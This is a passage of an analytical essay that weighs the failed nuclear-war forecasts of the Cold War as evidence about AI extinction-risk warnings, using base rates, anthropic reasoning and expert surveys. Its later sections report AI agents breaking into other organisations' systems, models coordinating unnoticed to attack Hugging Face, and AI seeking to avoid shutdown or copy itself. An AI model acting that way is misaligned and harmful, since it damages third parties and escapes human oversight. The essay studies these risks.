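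### Before 1914

Lists of failed warnings often begin after the First World War, as Mueller's does, and so leave out the people who saw that war coming. The financier Ivan Bloch argued in a huge study of future war, published at the end of the nineteenth century, that the magazine rifle and other new weapons had made war between great powers suicidal. Drèze notes that Bloch also expected "terrible bloodshed" until people had learned this from experience, and that many of his predictions seemed extravagant at the time but proved correct. Bloch expected armies to dig trenches and fight to exhaustion, as they did from 1914.

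Bloch called war between great powers suicide, and also impossible, by which he meant that no country could gain by it. The First World War then destroyed the German, Austro-Hungarian, Russian and Ottoman empires. It would be perverse to count his forecast as a failure just because the war happened and European civilisation survived it.

The opposite mistake was at least as serious. In 1913 David Starr Jordan, the first president of Stanford University, wrote about the great European war that was "ever threatening, ever impending, and which never comes", and concluded that it never would. He was reasoning from a record of false alarms, much as sceptics about AI do now, and he was proved wrong within about a year. A list that includes Snow's error should also include Jordan's, although a single error discredits neither reasoning from past false alarms nor warnings in general.

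### Tetlock's experts

The best-known study of expert political forecasts began partly as a response to arguments about nuclear war. In the mid-1980s Tetlock was a junior member of an American research committee on preventing nuclear war. Liberals feared that Reagan was making war more likely, and conservatives thought the Soviet system could not reform itself. Neither group foresaw Gorbachev, yet both later explained him in ways that left their views intact. Tetlock decided to collect forecasts in advance so that nobody could revise them once the outcome was known.

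Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) drew on about 27,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions offered three possible futures, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same, and the experts gave a probability for each. On average, they did worse than they would have by giving all three the same probability. Simple rules, such as predicting that a recent trend would continue, did better.

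The experts were too confident in both directions. About a quarter of the events they considered certain did not happen, and about 15% of those they considered impossible did. The study is a good reason to distrust both Snow's certainty and anyone who calls a catastrophe impossible.

Experts who explained everything with one big idea were less accurate than those who drew on many, especially in long-range forecasts in their own field. Experts whom the media consulted more often also tended to be less accurate. If the same was true during the Cold War, a list of famous nuclear forecasters would make experts in general look less accurate than they were.

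Tetlock also recorded how experts defended their failed forecasts, often by saying that the predicted event had nearly happened. Russell's explanation of the Cuban crisis is a defence of this kind. It is not necessarily wrong, since the crisis was dangerous, but forecasters accept near misses much more readily as a defence of their own predictions than of their opponents'.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, published by Tetlock and three colleagues in 2023, covers predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next five, ten and twenty-five years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore help with some long-range questions. But nuclear weapons spread slowly and the process involves many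 countries, so success at predicting it may not carry over to predicting a world war.

### What a fair count would need

A survey gives a fairer sample than any list of quotations because it counts everyone's answer, including the dull ones. In 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar published the views of 85 national security experts. On average, they estimated a 29% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and no attack occurred. The estimate may have been too high, but it still implied that an attack was unlikely, so the experts' forecast is much less clearly a failure than Snow's.

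Surveys from the Cold War itself would be more useful. In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of RAND, a research organisation that advised the American military, published forecasts by panels of experts, including one panel on the probability and prevention of war. But a few panels cannot represent forty years of warnings.

To cover the whole period, researchers would have to choose their sources by a rule before knowing what they contained. They might take every article about the risk of war in a set of journals from 1945 to 1991 and record each forecast, including forecasts of peace, with its deadline and conditions. They would need to separate forecasts of war from forecasts of extinction and decide in advance what would count as meeting a condition such as Szilard's.

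Historians would also have to turn the forecasters' words into numbers. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to report that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the work, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. They had agreed on the phrase but differed this much about its meaning, so a historian cannot safely assign a probability to Szilard's "slim".

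Nobody appears to have made such a count for nuclear war, though people have for other subjects. In 1967 the strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had a panel judge the whole list in 2002, and it found that fewer than half had arrived on time. The result was informative because each innovation could succeed or fail separately. A complete count of nuclear forecasts would give a much better picture of what experts believed, but most of the forecasts, like those on Mueller's list, would still be about a single war.

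## How far eighty years without nuclear war can move a probability

Even if the famous forecasts were all about a single war, eighty years without that war is still evidence. It all but rules out the view that war was nearly certain but barely counts against the view that there was a small risk every year.

### The arithmetic of eighty peaceful years

A hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate for nuclear war is 1% every year, each year has a 99% chance of passing without one. The chance of getting through two years without a war is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, and the chance of getting through eighty is 0.99 to the power of 80, or about 45%.

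The table gives the same calculation for other rates. The last column is for someone who began with 50% credence in that row's rate and 50% in a yearly risk of 0.1%.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of eighty peaceful years | Credence left in this rate, from a start of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | n/a |
| 1% | 45% | 33% |
| 2% | 20% | 18% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

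Snow's forecast implied a yearly risk of about 37%, which would have made eighty years without nuclear war practically impossible. At 1% a year, the chance of getting through eighty years without one is 45%. That chance is only about twice as high at 0.1% a year, so someone undecided between those two rates should lean towards the lower one without ruling out the higher. The evidence against a rate becomes strong at around 4% a year, where the chance is about one in twenty-five. Starting the count in 1949, when a second country became a nuclear power, only raises the chance at 1% a year from 45% to 47%.

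Wars between great powers were rare even before 1945. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, gives an average of about two per century in the modern era and notes that their absence since 1945 could be chance. Two per century is roughly 2% a year, so if nothing had changed in 1945, the world would have had a one-in-five chance of going eighty years without one.

Rendall thinks the yearly risk of nuclear war is probably closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million, and that war is therefore practically inevitable in the long run. Russell argued much the same about accidental war. At one in a hundred, war becomes more likely than not after 69 years. But on a scale of powers of ten, one in five thousand is also closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million, and at that rate war becomes more likely than not only after almost 3,500 years. Eighty years without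 nuclear war is weak evidence about which of these rates is right.

The real risk surely varied from year to year, and it may rise in future. If it had been one in three in 1962 and 0.1% in every other year, the chance of eighty years without nuclear war would have been 62%, so the record is quite compatible with Kennedy's estimate for Cuba. It is much less compatible with a long series of equally dangerous near misses. If ten incidents had each had a 25% chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten would have been about 6%. A commenter in the online discussion *nuclear war anthropics* suggests that when such estimates imply so small a chance of survival, probably either the estimates are wrong or the incidents were not independent.

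### How quickly to lose trust in a warning

People often lose trust in warnings faster than this arithmetic justifies. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander describes commentators who thought fears of escalation in Ukraine had been refuted because the United States had supplied one new type of weapon after another and Vladimir Putin had not started a world war.

Alexander compares a theory on which each new type of weapon delivered carries a 2% chance that Putin uses a tactical nuclear weapon with a theory on which the chance is zero. Three deliveries without a nuclear attack have a probability of about 94% on the first theory and 100% on the second, so someone who began at even odds should now give the first theory 48.5%. Eighty such deliveries would lower that to about 17%, so a person who repeats a 2% warning every year can be refuted, but only after decades.

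A warning that gives a higher probability can be discredited much sooner. Alexander imagines a pundit who says before each American election that the Republicans will set up a dictatorship if they win. If the pundit puts the chance at 90%, and a listener who thinks it is almost zero starts by giving both opinions equal weight, the listener's estimate is 45%. After three Republican terms without a dictatorship, it should fall to 0.09%. If the pundit had said 2%, those three terms would have changed the listener's estimate very little.

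Snow and Morgenthau resemble the pundit who says 90%, so listeners had good reason to stop trusting them quickly. An AI researcher's forecast of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is more like the one about weapons deliveries. Alexander is mainly concerned with dangers that grow at each step, such as rising doses of an untested drug. In those cases, a run of safe early steps is even weaker evidence that later steps will be safe.

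### How firm the first estimate was

Two people who both put the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year can still change their estimates by different amounts after the same period of peace. Dynomight's blog post *Datasets that change the odds you exist* (2024) starts from a 25% chance that the Cuban crisis would have led to nuclear war and a 4% chance each year of another crisis as grave, which multiply to a yearly risk of 1%. Sixty-two years then pass without a nuclear war.

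Someone who was almost sure that the annual risk of nuclear war was very close to 1% should now think it is 0.986%. Someone whose best guess was 1%, but who thought it could easily be much lower or several times higher, should now think it is about 0.637%. The second estimate falls further because eighty years without nuclear war make the higher rates less likely, and the first person had already given those rates almost no weight.

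We can express how firm an estimate is as the number of years of observation it is worth. Suppose an estimate of 1% a year is worth a hundred years of observation with one nuclear war in them. Adding eighty years without one gives one war in 180 years, or about 0.56% a year. If the estimate is worth a thousand years with ten wars in them, adding the same eighty years gives ten wars in 1,080 years, or about 0.93% a year.

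Dynomight doubts that anyone could be so sure about something as complicated as the causes of nuclear war, and concludes that people should lower their estimates, "but just a bit". That seems right. A reasonable person who thought in 1945 that the risk was 1% a year might now think it is half that. Lowering the estimate from 1% to almost zero would require other evidence, such as Mueller's historical argument that the great powers never wanted another major war.

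### Carrying the evidence over to AI

So far, the eighty years without nuclear war have changed only estimates of nuclear risk. They can also change an estimate of AI risk, because they are evidence about experts who warn of catastrophe. The following example uses invented numbers to show how.

Suppose a person thinks the nuclear experts and the AI researchers either both exaggerate the dangers or both don't, and gives each possibility a 50% chance. The person puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 2% if they exaggerate and 18% if they don't. The overall estimate is the average, 10%.

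The person also thinks the annual risk of nuclear war was 0.1% if the experts exaggerated and 1% if they didn't. Eighty years without nuclear war had a 92% chance in the first case and a 45% chance in the second. The probability that experts exaggerate therefore rises from 50% to about 67%. The new estimate for AI is 67% of 2% plus 33% of 18%, or about 7%.

Suppose we change only the annual nuclear risk, to 5% if the experts did not exaggerate. Eighty years without nuclear war would then have had less than a 2% chance if they were right. The person should become about 98% sure that experts exaggerate, and the estimate for AI falls to about 2%.

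The result therefore depends heavily on what the nuclear experts claimed. Snow's forecast implied far more than 5% a year. The security experts whom Senator Lugar surveyed in 2005 implied about 3.4%, though that covered any nuclear attack, not only a general war. McGeorge Bundy thought even the Cuban crisis might have carried a risk of only one in a hundred, which suggests a yearly figure well below 1%. The estimate for AI will end up near 2% if we treat Snow as typical of the experts, but will stay close to 10% if we treat Bundy as typical.

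The calculation also assumed that the nuclear experts and the AI researchers are equally reliable. If there is a 50% chance that they are, and otherwise the nuclear record is irrelevant to the AI researchers, then the absence of nuclear war has half as much effect on the estimate for AI. The next table shows how the two assumptions combine, with every estimate starting at 10%.

| Yearly nuclear risk if experts do not exaggerate | AI risk if reliability is certainly shared | AI risk if there is a 50% chance it is shared | AI risk if there is a 20% chance it is shared |
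|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.2% | 8.6% | 9.4% |
| 2% | 4.8% | 7.4% | 9.0% |
| 5% | 2.3% | 6.1% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 8.4% |

The rows for 5% and 10% are nearly the same because the absence of nuclear war already makes it almost certain that the nuclear experts exaggerated. More evidence of the same kind would add little. Only a closer link between the nuclear experts and the AI experts could lower the estimate for AI much further.

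No entry can fall below 2% either, because the person assumed that AI would carry that much risk even if the experts exaggerate. This assumption matters as much as anything in the nuclear record. In the 5% case, the nuclear experts exaggerated fiftyfold, from 0.1% to 5%, but the AI researchers exaggerated only ninefold, from 2% to 18%. If the AI researchers might exaggerate fiftyfold too, the risk if they did exaggerate would be 0.36%, and the person's estimate would start at about 9% and finish at about 0.7%.

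The example also uses only one fact about the Cold War, that it ended without a nuclear war. Someone who finds the incidents of 1962 and 1983 alarming should lower the estimate for AI by less, because near misses are more likely if the danger was real. Mueller's evidence that the great powers had little wish to fight would be a reason to lower it further.

### Counting inventions

In 2023, Freitas-Groff left the experts out and counted technologies instead, in the study whose reference classes gave such different risks of extinction from AI. Freitas-Groff describes this early attempt as rough and not the last word. Nuclear weapons belong to its class of threatening inventions, and its other classes include existing AI systems and defective products.

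For that class, Freitas-Groff listed past inventions that a reasonable person might once have feared would cause extinction. None did, but there are too few cases to justify estimating the rate at zero, just as three heads in a row don't show that a coin can never land tails. The usual remedy is to start with a prior, a probability assigned before looking at any cases, and lower it for each case that didn't end in extinction.

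The study's prior works as if the forecaster had already seen one case and counted it as half a catastrophe, so the estimate starts at 50%. Each harmless invention adds one to the number of cases and nothing to the number of catastrophes, so after n of them the estimate is 0.5/(n + 1). That is 25% after one harmless invention and about 4.5% after ten.

The estimate then depends on how many inventions there were, and Freitas-Groff counted them in three ways. Grouping similar inventions into categories gave a 5% chance of extinction within fifty years, which by the formula means nine categories. Counting each invention separately gave 0.6%, which means about eighty. The third method took the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly call extinction risks, and assumed that the same share of past inventions would have seemed as threatening. It gave 6.3%, which means about seven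 inventions.

Decisions such as whether to count two kinds of bomb as one invention or two therefore make a tenfold difference. The prior matters at least as much. A common alternative gives equal weight to every possible rate of catastrophe from 0% to 100%, which leads to the formula 1/(n + 2). A more optimistic forecaster might use the study's method but start at 1% instead of 50%.

| Prior | After 1 harmless invention | After 10 | After 80 |
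|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 50%, as in the study | 25% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Every rate equally likely | 33% | 8.3% | 1.2% |
| Starts at 1% | 0.5% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

The highest entry is more than two thousand times the lowest, and none of that difference comes from facts about nuclear weapons or AI. The first column applies to someone who thinks only nuclear weapons are similar enough to AI to belong in the reference class. With only one case, the answer is little more than the prior the forecaster happened to choose.

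The nuclear record also has very little effect on the estimate when it is one entry in a longer list. If nuclear weapons are one of the study's nine categories, leaving them out would raise the estimate from 5% to about 5.6%, a difference of about half a percentage point. Even that may overstate the record's effect, because the weapons still exist and could yet cause a catastrophe.

Freitas-Groff also calculated how high the risk of extinction from such inventions could be before our survival so far would be very surprising. With nine categories, the risk from each could be as high as 40%, and there would still be a 1% chance that none caused extinction. With a single case, the same test can rule out only risks above 99%.

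Freitas-Groff thinks the estimates from inventions are probably too high, because they start from 50% and ignore other evidence, such as the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have survived. That survival is a good reason to think people are hard to wipe out by natural means, but a weaker one to think they would survive a technology that nobody had until recently.

The base rate also depends on which species are counted in the class of newly intelligent species, to which Freitas-Groff gives the most weight. About half of all large animal species died out after humans reached their continents, so the base rate is 50% if humans are the only relevant species. But other great apes are intelligent too, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows they have not driven anything to extinction. Averaging over eight great ape species gives about 6%, and averaging over 450 primate species gives about 0.1%.

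The record of existing AI systems was even less helpful. Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the chance of an AI accident that killed eight billion people by fitting several statistical curves to a database of AI accidents, but none fitted the data properly.

The study is useful because it makes these choices explicit. Anyone who argues from past inventions that a 5% risk of extinction is reasonable, or that it is absurdly exaggerated, has chosen a prior and a way of counting, and can be asked to defend both.

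### Histories that leave nobody to look back

As far as anyone knows, every prediction that the world was about to end has failed. The post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* discusses Ryan Briggs's version of the argument from this record. One reason to be cautious about the argument is that if such a prediction had come true, nobody would be here to record it. Torres mentioned this observation selection effect in criticising Pinker.

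*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives the best-known account of how survivors can underestimate the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose that an enormous volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in each million years, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of a thousand planets like Earth, 500 would have no eruption over a million years, and all of those would still have people. The other 500 would have an eruption, and 50 of those would still have people. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or one in eleven, would then have an eruption in their past. Their inhabitants would see a rate of about 9% when the true rate was 50%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5.

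This factor is larger for deadlier events. If a type of event would certainly kill everyone, people will never find one in their past, however common it is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for such events. They were writing mainly about natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and they note that we can generally learn little from deep history about dangers that humans create.

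If their reasoning applied to nuclear war, the peace since 1945 would be no evidence about how dangerous the Cold War was. In *Nuclear Fine-Tuning and the Illusion of Teleology*, Reed defends a similar conclusion by comparing it with a debate about God. Some people argue that the laws of physics suit life so well that someone must have designed them. Others reply that if there are many universes, some will suit life by chance, and living things will find themselves in one of those. Reed argues that if this reply works, a similar one undermines inferring a low risk from the absence of a nuclear catastrophe. A reader who doesn't accept the reply about universes therefore need not accept the one about nuclear war.

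Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the bias does not exist. Thomas accepts that survivors on a dangerous planet will see fewer eruptions than the true rate implies. But dangerous planets seldom have survivors, so life's long survival is itself evidence that a planet is safe. Thomas concludes that the two effects cancel, which makes the observed rate a fair guide to the true rate.

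The volcano example can also illustrate this with a million planets where the chance of an eruption is 50% in each period, and a million calmer ones where it is one in eleven. People on both kinds have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. After eleven periods, about 540 of the dangerous planets and 39,000 of the calmer ones have people who find exactly one eruption in their past. Someone with that record should therefore think they are about seventy times as likely to live on a calmer planet, where the true rate matches what they have seen, as on a dangerous one.

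Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history from a safe distance. Nobody would deny that the Martian can treat our survival as evidence, because the Martian could have seen humanity die out and did not. People on Earth know the same facts, and Thomas thinks they should draw the same conclusion. *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar case by replacing death with something harmless. Suppose a catastrophe might permanently turn the sky from blue to green. People who still see a blue sky would be wrong to argue that they are bound to underestimate the risk of catastrophe.

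Armstrong, in *Anthropics made easy?*, asked seven people whether humanity's survival is evidence that the Cold War was less dangerous, and five wrongly said no. They may have been thinking that anyone able to discuss the question must have survived, which is true however great the danger was. But the question is how likely it is that the danger was great, given that humanity survived. A commenter on the post compares this to a game show in which six contestants face a challenge that a third of them pass, and six others face one that half of them pass. Two pass the harder challenge and three pass the easier one, so a contestant who passes probably had the easier one, and can work this out without hearing from those who failed.

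The critics seem to be right, although this depends on unsettled questions about how people should reason from their own existence, as Thomas acknowledges. Survival can be strong evidence when the record is long enough. Thomas discusses a study of humanity's survival over about 200,000 years. That record favours a natural extinction risk of one in 100 million a year over one of about one in 14,000 by a factor of a million. Eighty years without nuclear war is weak evidence mostly because the period is short.

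For nuclear war, the dispute matters less than it seems to, because many people would survive under most estimates. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD*, a post about mutually assured destruction, suggests that the selection effect depends on how many people would be alive today if there had been a war, compared with how many are alive now. If a war would have killed nearly everyone, almost all the people who could ask the question would live in peaceful histories, but if most people would have survived, many would now be looking back on a war.

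This can be tested on the earlier example, in which peace lowered the estimated risk from AI from 10% to 7.2%. Suppose that selection effects are real, and that a person should ask what share of everyone who might be alive today would see a past without nuclear war. If a nuclear war would have killed everybody, the share is 100% whatever the risk of war was, and the estimate stays at 10%. If it would have left three billion of eight billion people alive, roughly as in Xia's estimate, the estimate falls to 8.6%. If it would have left seven billion alive, the estimate falls to 7.4%, close to the 7.2% without a selection effect.

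The commenter in *nuclear war anthropics* objects that a war could produce a selection effect without killing everyone, since it would destroy many universities and leave fewer people interested in such questions. This effect would move the estimate somewhat closer to 10%. But historians would probably still be writing about a nuclear war that had killed a billion people.

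## Whether nuclear experts and AI experts are equally good guides

Eighty years without nuclear war are a reason to discount warnings about AI only if AI experts are prone to the same mistakes as the nuclear forecasters. The two groups differ in what they know, what they have tried to predict, how much their members agree with one another, and what they gain from being believed.

### What each group knew

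The physicists' forecasts about the bomb itself were good. The Franck Report, for example, correctly judged how soon another country could build one. The forecasts that failed were about whether governments would go to war, and knowing nuclear physics is little help in predicting that.

No kind of training seems to have helped much in predicting a nuclear war. Scientists forecasting outside their subject failed, but Morgenthau, who had spent a career studying how states behave, was as wrong as Snow, and Tetlock's political experts did badly too. Consulting more political scientists may therefore not greatly improve the political part of a forecast about AI.

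AI researchers have the advantage of building and testing the systems whose behaviour they forecast, but an extinction forecast covers much more than that behaviour. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a project with people who disagreed about AI risk. Their disagreement came largely from four questions: how soon AI systems will far surpass people, how often such systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for them to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. AI researchers know more than most people about the first two, though nobody has yet built the kind of system they are forecasting. The third is largely about biology, weapons and infrastructure, and the fourth is about governments and companies.

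The nuclear record bears mainly on the fourth question, but it can still change the overall estimate a lot. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that AI far surpasses people this century, a 25% chance that it then has dangerous goals, a 50% chance that it could then kill everyone, and a 50% chance that society fails to stop it. These invented figures multiply to a 5% risk of extinction. If this person concludes from the Cold War that governments handle such dangers much better than experts expect, they might lower the last figure to 10%, which would reduce the risk of extinction to 1%. Someone who thinks the world was merely lucky would keep the last figure at 50%.

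Even people who know a lot about AI may not know the arguments that it is dangerous. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a survey by Field in which 78% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as avoiding shutdown. This does not show that unworried researchers are wrong, since an astronomer can reject astrology without knowing its vocabulary, but many of them have probably never considered the argument.

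### A demonstrated danger and an argued one

By the end of 1945, the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. The claim that AI could end humanity still rests on argument and on partial evidence from present systems. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into other organisations' computers. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) lists incidents involving agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In *AI面临失控* ("AI faces loss of control"), the Chinese journalist 杨 describes models that coordinated unnoticed through a message board to attack Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share their work. These incidents show that AI systems can break into computers and cooperate unnoticed, but not that a system would try to take control permanently or would succeed.

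A sceptic can argue that this makes AI researchers less reliable than the nuclear forecasters. The nuclear forecasters warned about a weapon whose effects anyone could see in photographs, and many still overestimated the chance of disaster. AI researchers have to be right about both how people will behave and a mechanism that nobody has demonstrated.

People worried about AI can draw the opposite conclusion from the same difference. Political leaders may have been careful with nuclear weapons because they knew exactly what the weapons did. If no AI disaster is early and small enough for leaders to learn the same lesson, they may be less careful with AI.

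Both arguments can be right. The lack of a demonstration makes it less likely that the danger is real, but it also makes it less likely that people would deal with a real danger in time. The second point will matter more to someone who already finds the technical argument convincing, and the first to someone who finds it weak.

Today's AI researchers are in some ways more like the physicists of 1940 than those of 1960, because they are forecasting a technology that nobody has built yet. Frisch and Peierls were right when they told the British government that an atomic bomb was possible. Szilard had also been right about the chain reaction, but he later popularised the idea of a cobalt bomb that could kill everyone, which it could not have done. Even within their own field, then, experts can be right that a technology will work and wrong that it could kill everyone.

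### What AI researchers think

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the most widely quoted survey of AI researchers. It invited about 20,000 people, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and 2,778 took part, about one in seven. One question, which set no deadline, asked how probable it was that progress in AI would lead to human extinction or to an equally lasting and serious loss of power for humanity. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 people answered it. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Even without the most extreme tenth, the answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

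Another question concerned the long-term result of building AI that outperforms people at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction. In the newer survey that Alexander cites, the median estimate for extinction or a similar loss of power was at least 10%. Researchers may have become more worried between the surveys, or different people may have chosen to answer.

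Because so many people did not reply, the result depends on who did. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them assumed the point of view of people who expect doom. If many sceptics did the same, the median is too high. Differences in who answers can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event about AI risk, answering a similar question before it began, gave a median of about 50%, ten times that of the researchers.

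Surveys that do not mention extinction give a different impression. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. For most, it was not the threat to human existence. This is compatible with a median of 5%, because people can take a risk seriously without it being their main worry. Many researchers are also worried enough to want limits. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

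Well-known experts disagree even more than the survey respondents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The highest is about ten thousand times the lowest, whereas Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates of the risk in the Cuban crisis differed by a factor of perhaps thirty to fifty. At least one of the AI experts must have very poor judgment about this risk, and a listener cannot find out which by trusting experts.

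Agreement among the experts would be good evidence only if they had reached it independently. Kauk asked 241 AI language models the extinction question, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Many of the models' explanations cited surveys or experts, and Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating an average of what people have written. People can repeat one another too. If the same book convinced a hundred researchers, their opinions would not be a hundred independent pieces of evidence, and neither were the opinions of Cold War intellectuals who read one another's essays.

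### Forecasters who considered both dangers

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Tetlock helped to run from June to October 2022, the same people answered questions about nuclear weapons and AI. Participants earned money for accurate forecasts and for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the typical specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the typical superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

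The superforecasters were much less worried than the specialists, but they still put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%, about five times their figure for nuclear war.

People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This is some evidence that a general tendency to worry affects both AI and nuclear forecasts, but it doesn't show whether the worried or the calm forecasters were closer to the truth.

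The specialists may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement consider AI one of the world's most serious problems. Half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The form of the question also mattered. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they could answer in odds, such as one in a million, than when they answered in percentages. The format probably affects specialists less, but nobody knows how much less.

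When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. On average, the specialists gave a 24.6% chance to the progress AI made on four tests, and the superforecasters gave it 9.7%. One of the tests was winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the specialists thought was 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%. AI achieved it in July 2025.

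Snow expected events to move much faster than they did, whereas these specialists underestimated how fast AI would improve. But they were predicting AI's abilities, and an expert can underestimate those and still exaggerate the harm that will follow. Across all subjects, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and neither did better than assuming that nothing would change. The more accurate forecasters on these short-range questions were no more or less worried about extinction than the less accurate ones, so the results do not show whose long-range estimates to trust.

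The institute's 2023 project investigated why people disagreed. It recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They read, argued and made forecasts over eight weeks. The typical worried participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25% at the start and 20% at the end, while the typical sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding.

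Much of the disagreement was about timing. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the worried group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in about 2045, and the sceptics in about 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. A commenter on the results argued that because the sceptics were clever people with good records, their refusal to change their minds was an extremely strong sign that the case for AI risk was too weak. That argument is reasonable, but assuming slow change also tends to make people underestimate AI progress, as most of the superforecasters in the tournament had done.

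The sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds more than theory would. One of the most useful tests was whether, by 2030, METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But the participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

The most recent estimates come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute questioned in May and June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts thought that if AI matched or surpassed the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be five times as likely as if AI remained only a capable assistant.

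| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Worried participants, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2% |
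| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 10% |

The outcomes in the table are not interchangeable. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave most people alive, and AI could take control permanently without killing that many. Anyone who quotes "the experts" on AI risk should therefore say which experts and which outcome.

### The alarm of 2026

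Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reports that in June 2026 Anthropic urged AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors. In July, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They saw a real risk that AI would improve too fast for people to understand or control it, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Another signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared AI that builds better AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction".

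Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Coxon said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger agreed, gave an estimate of more than 10%, and admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control. Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that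 "ridiculously high".

In September, after AI agents intruded on other organisations' systems, Amodei also called for slower development. President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI, wins".

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus replied to Coxon within two days in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus 2026). He accepts Coxon's account of what people at the companies think, but sees little reason to think they understand the world outside their technical field. He thinks they know almost nothing about war, and that none of them has properly explained how even a hostile superintelligence would kill every human.

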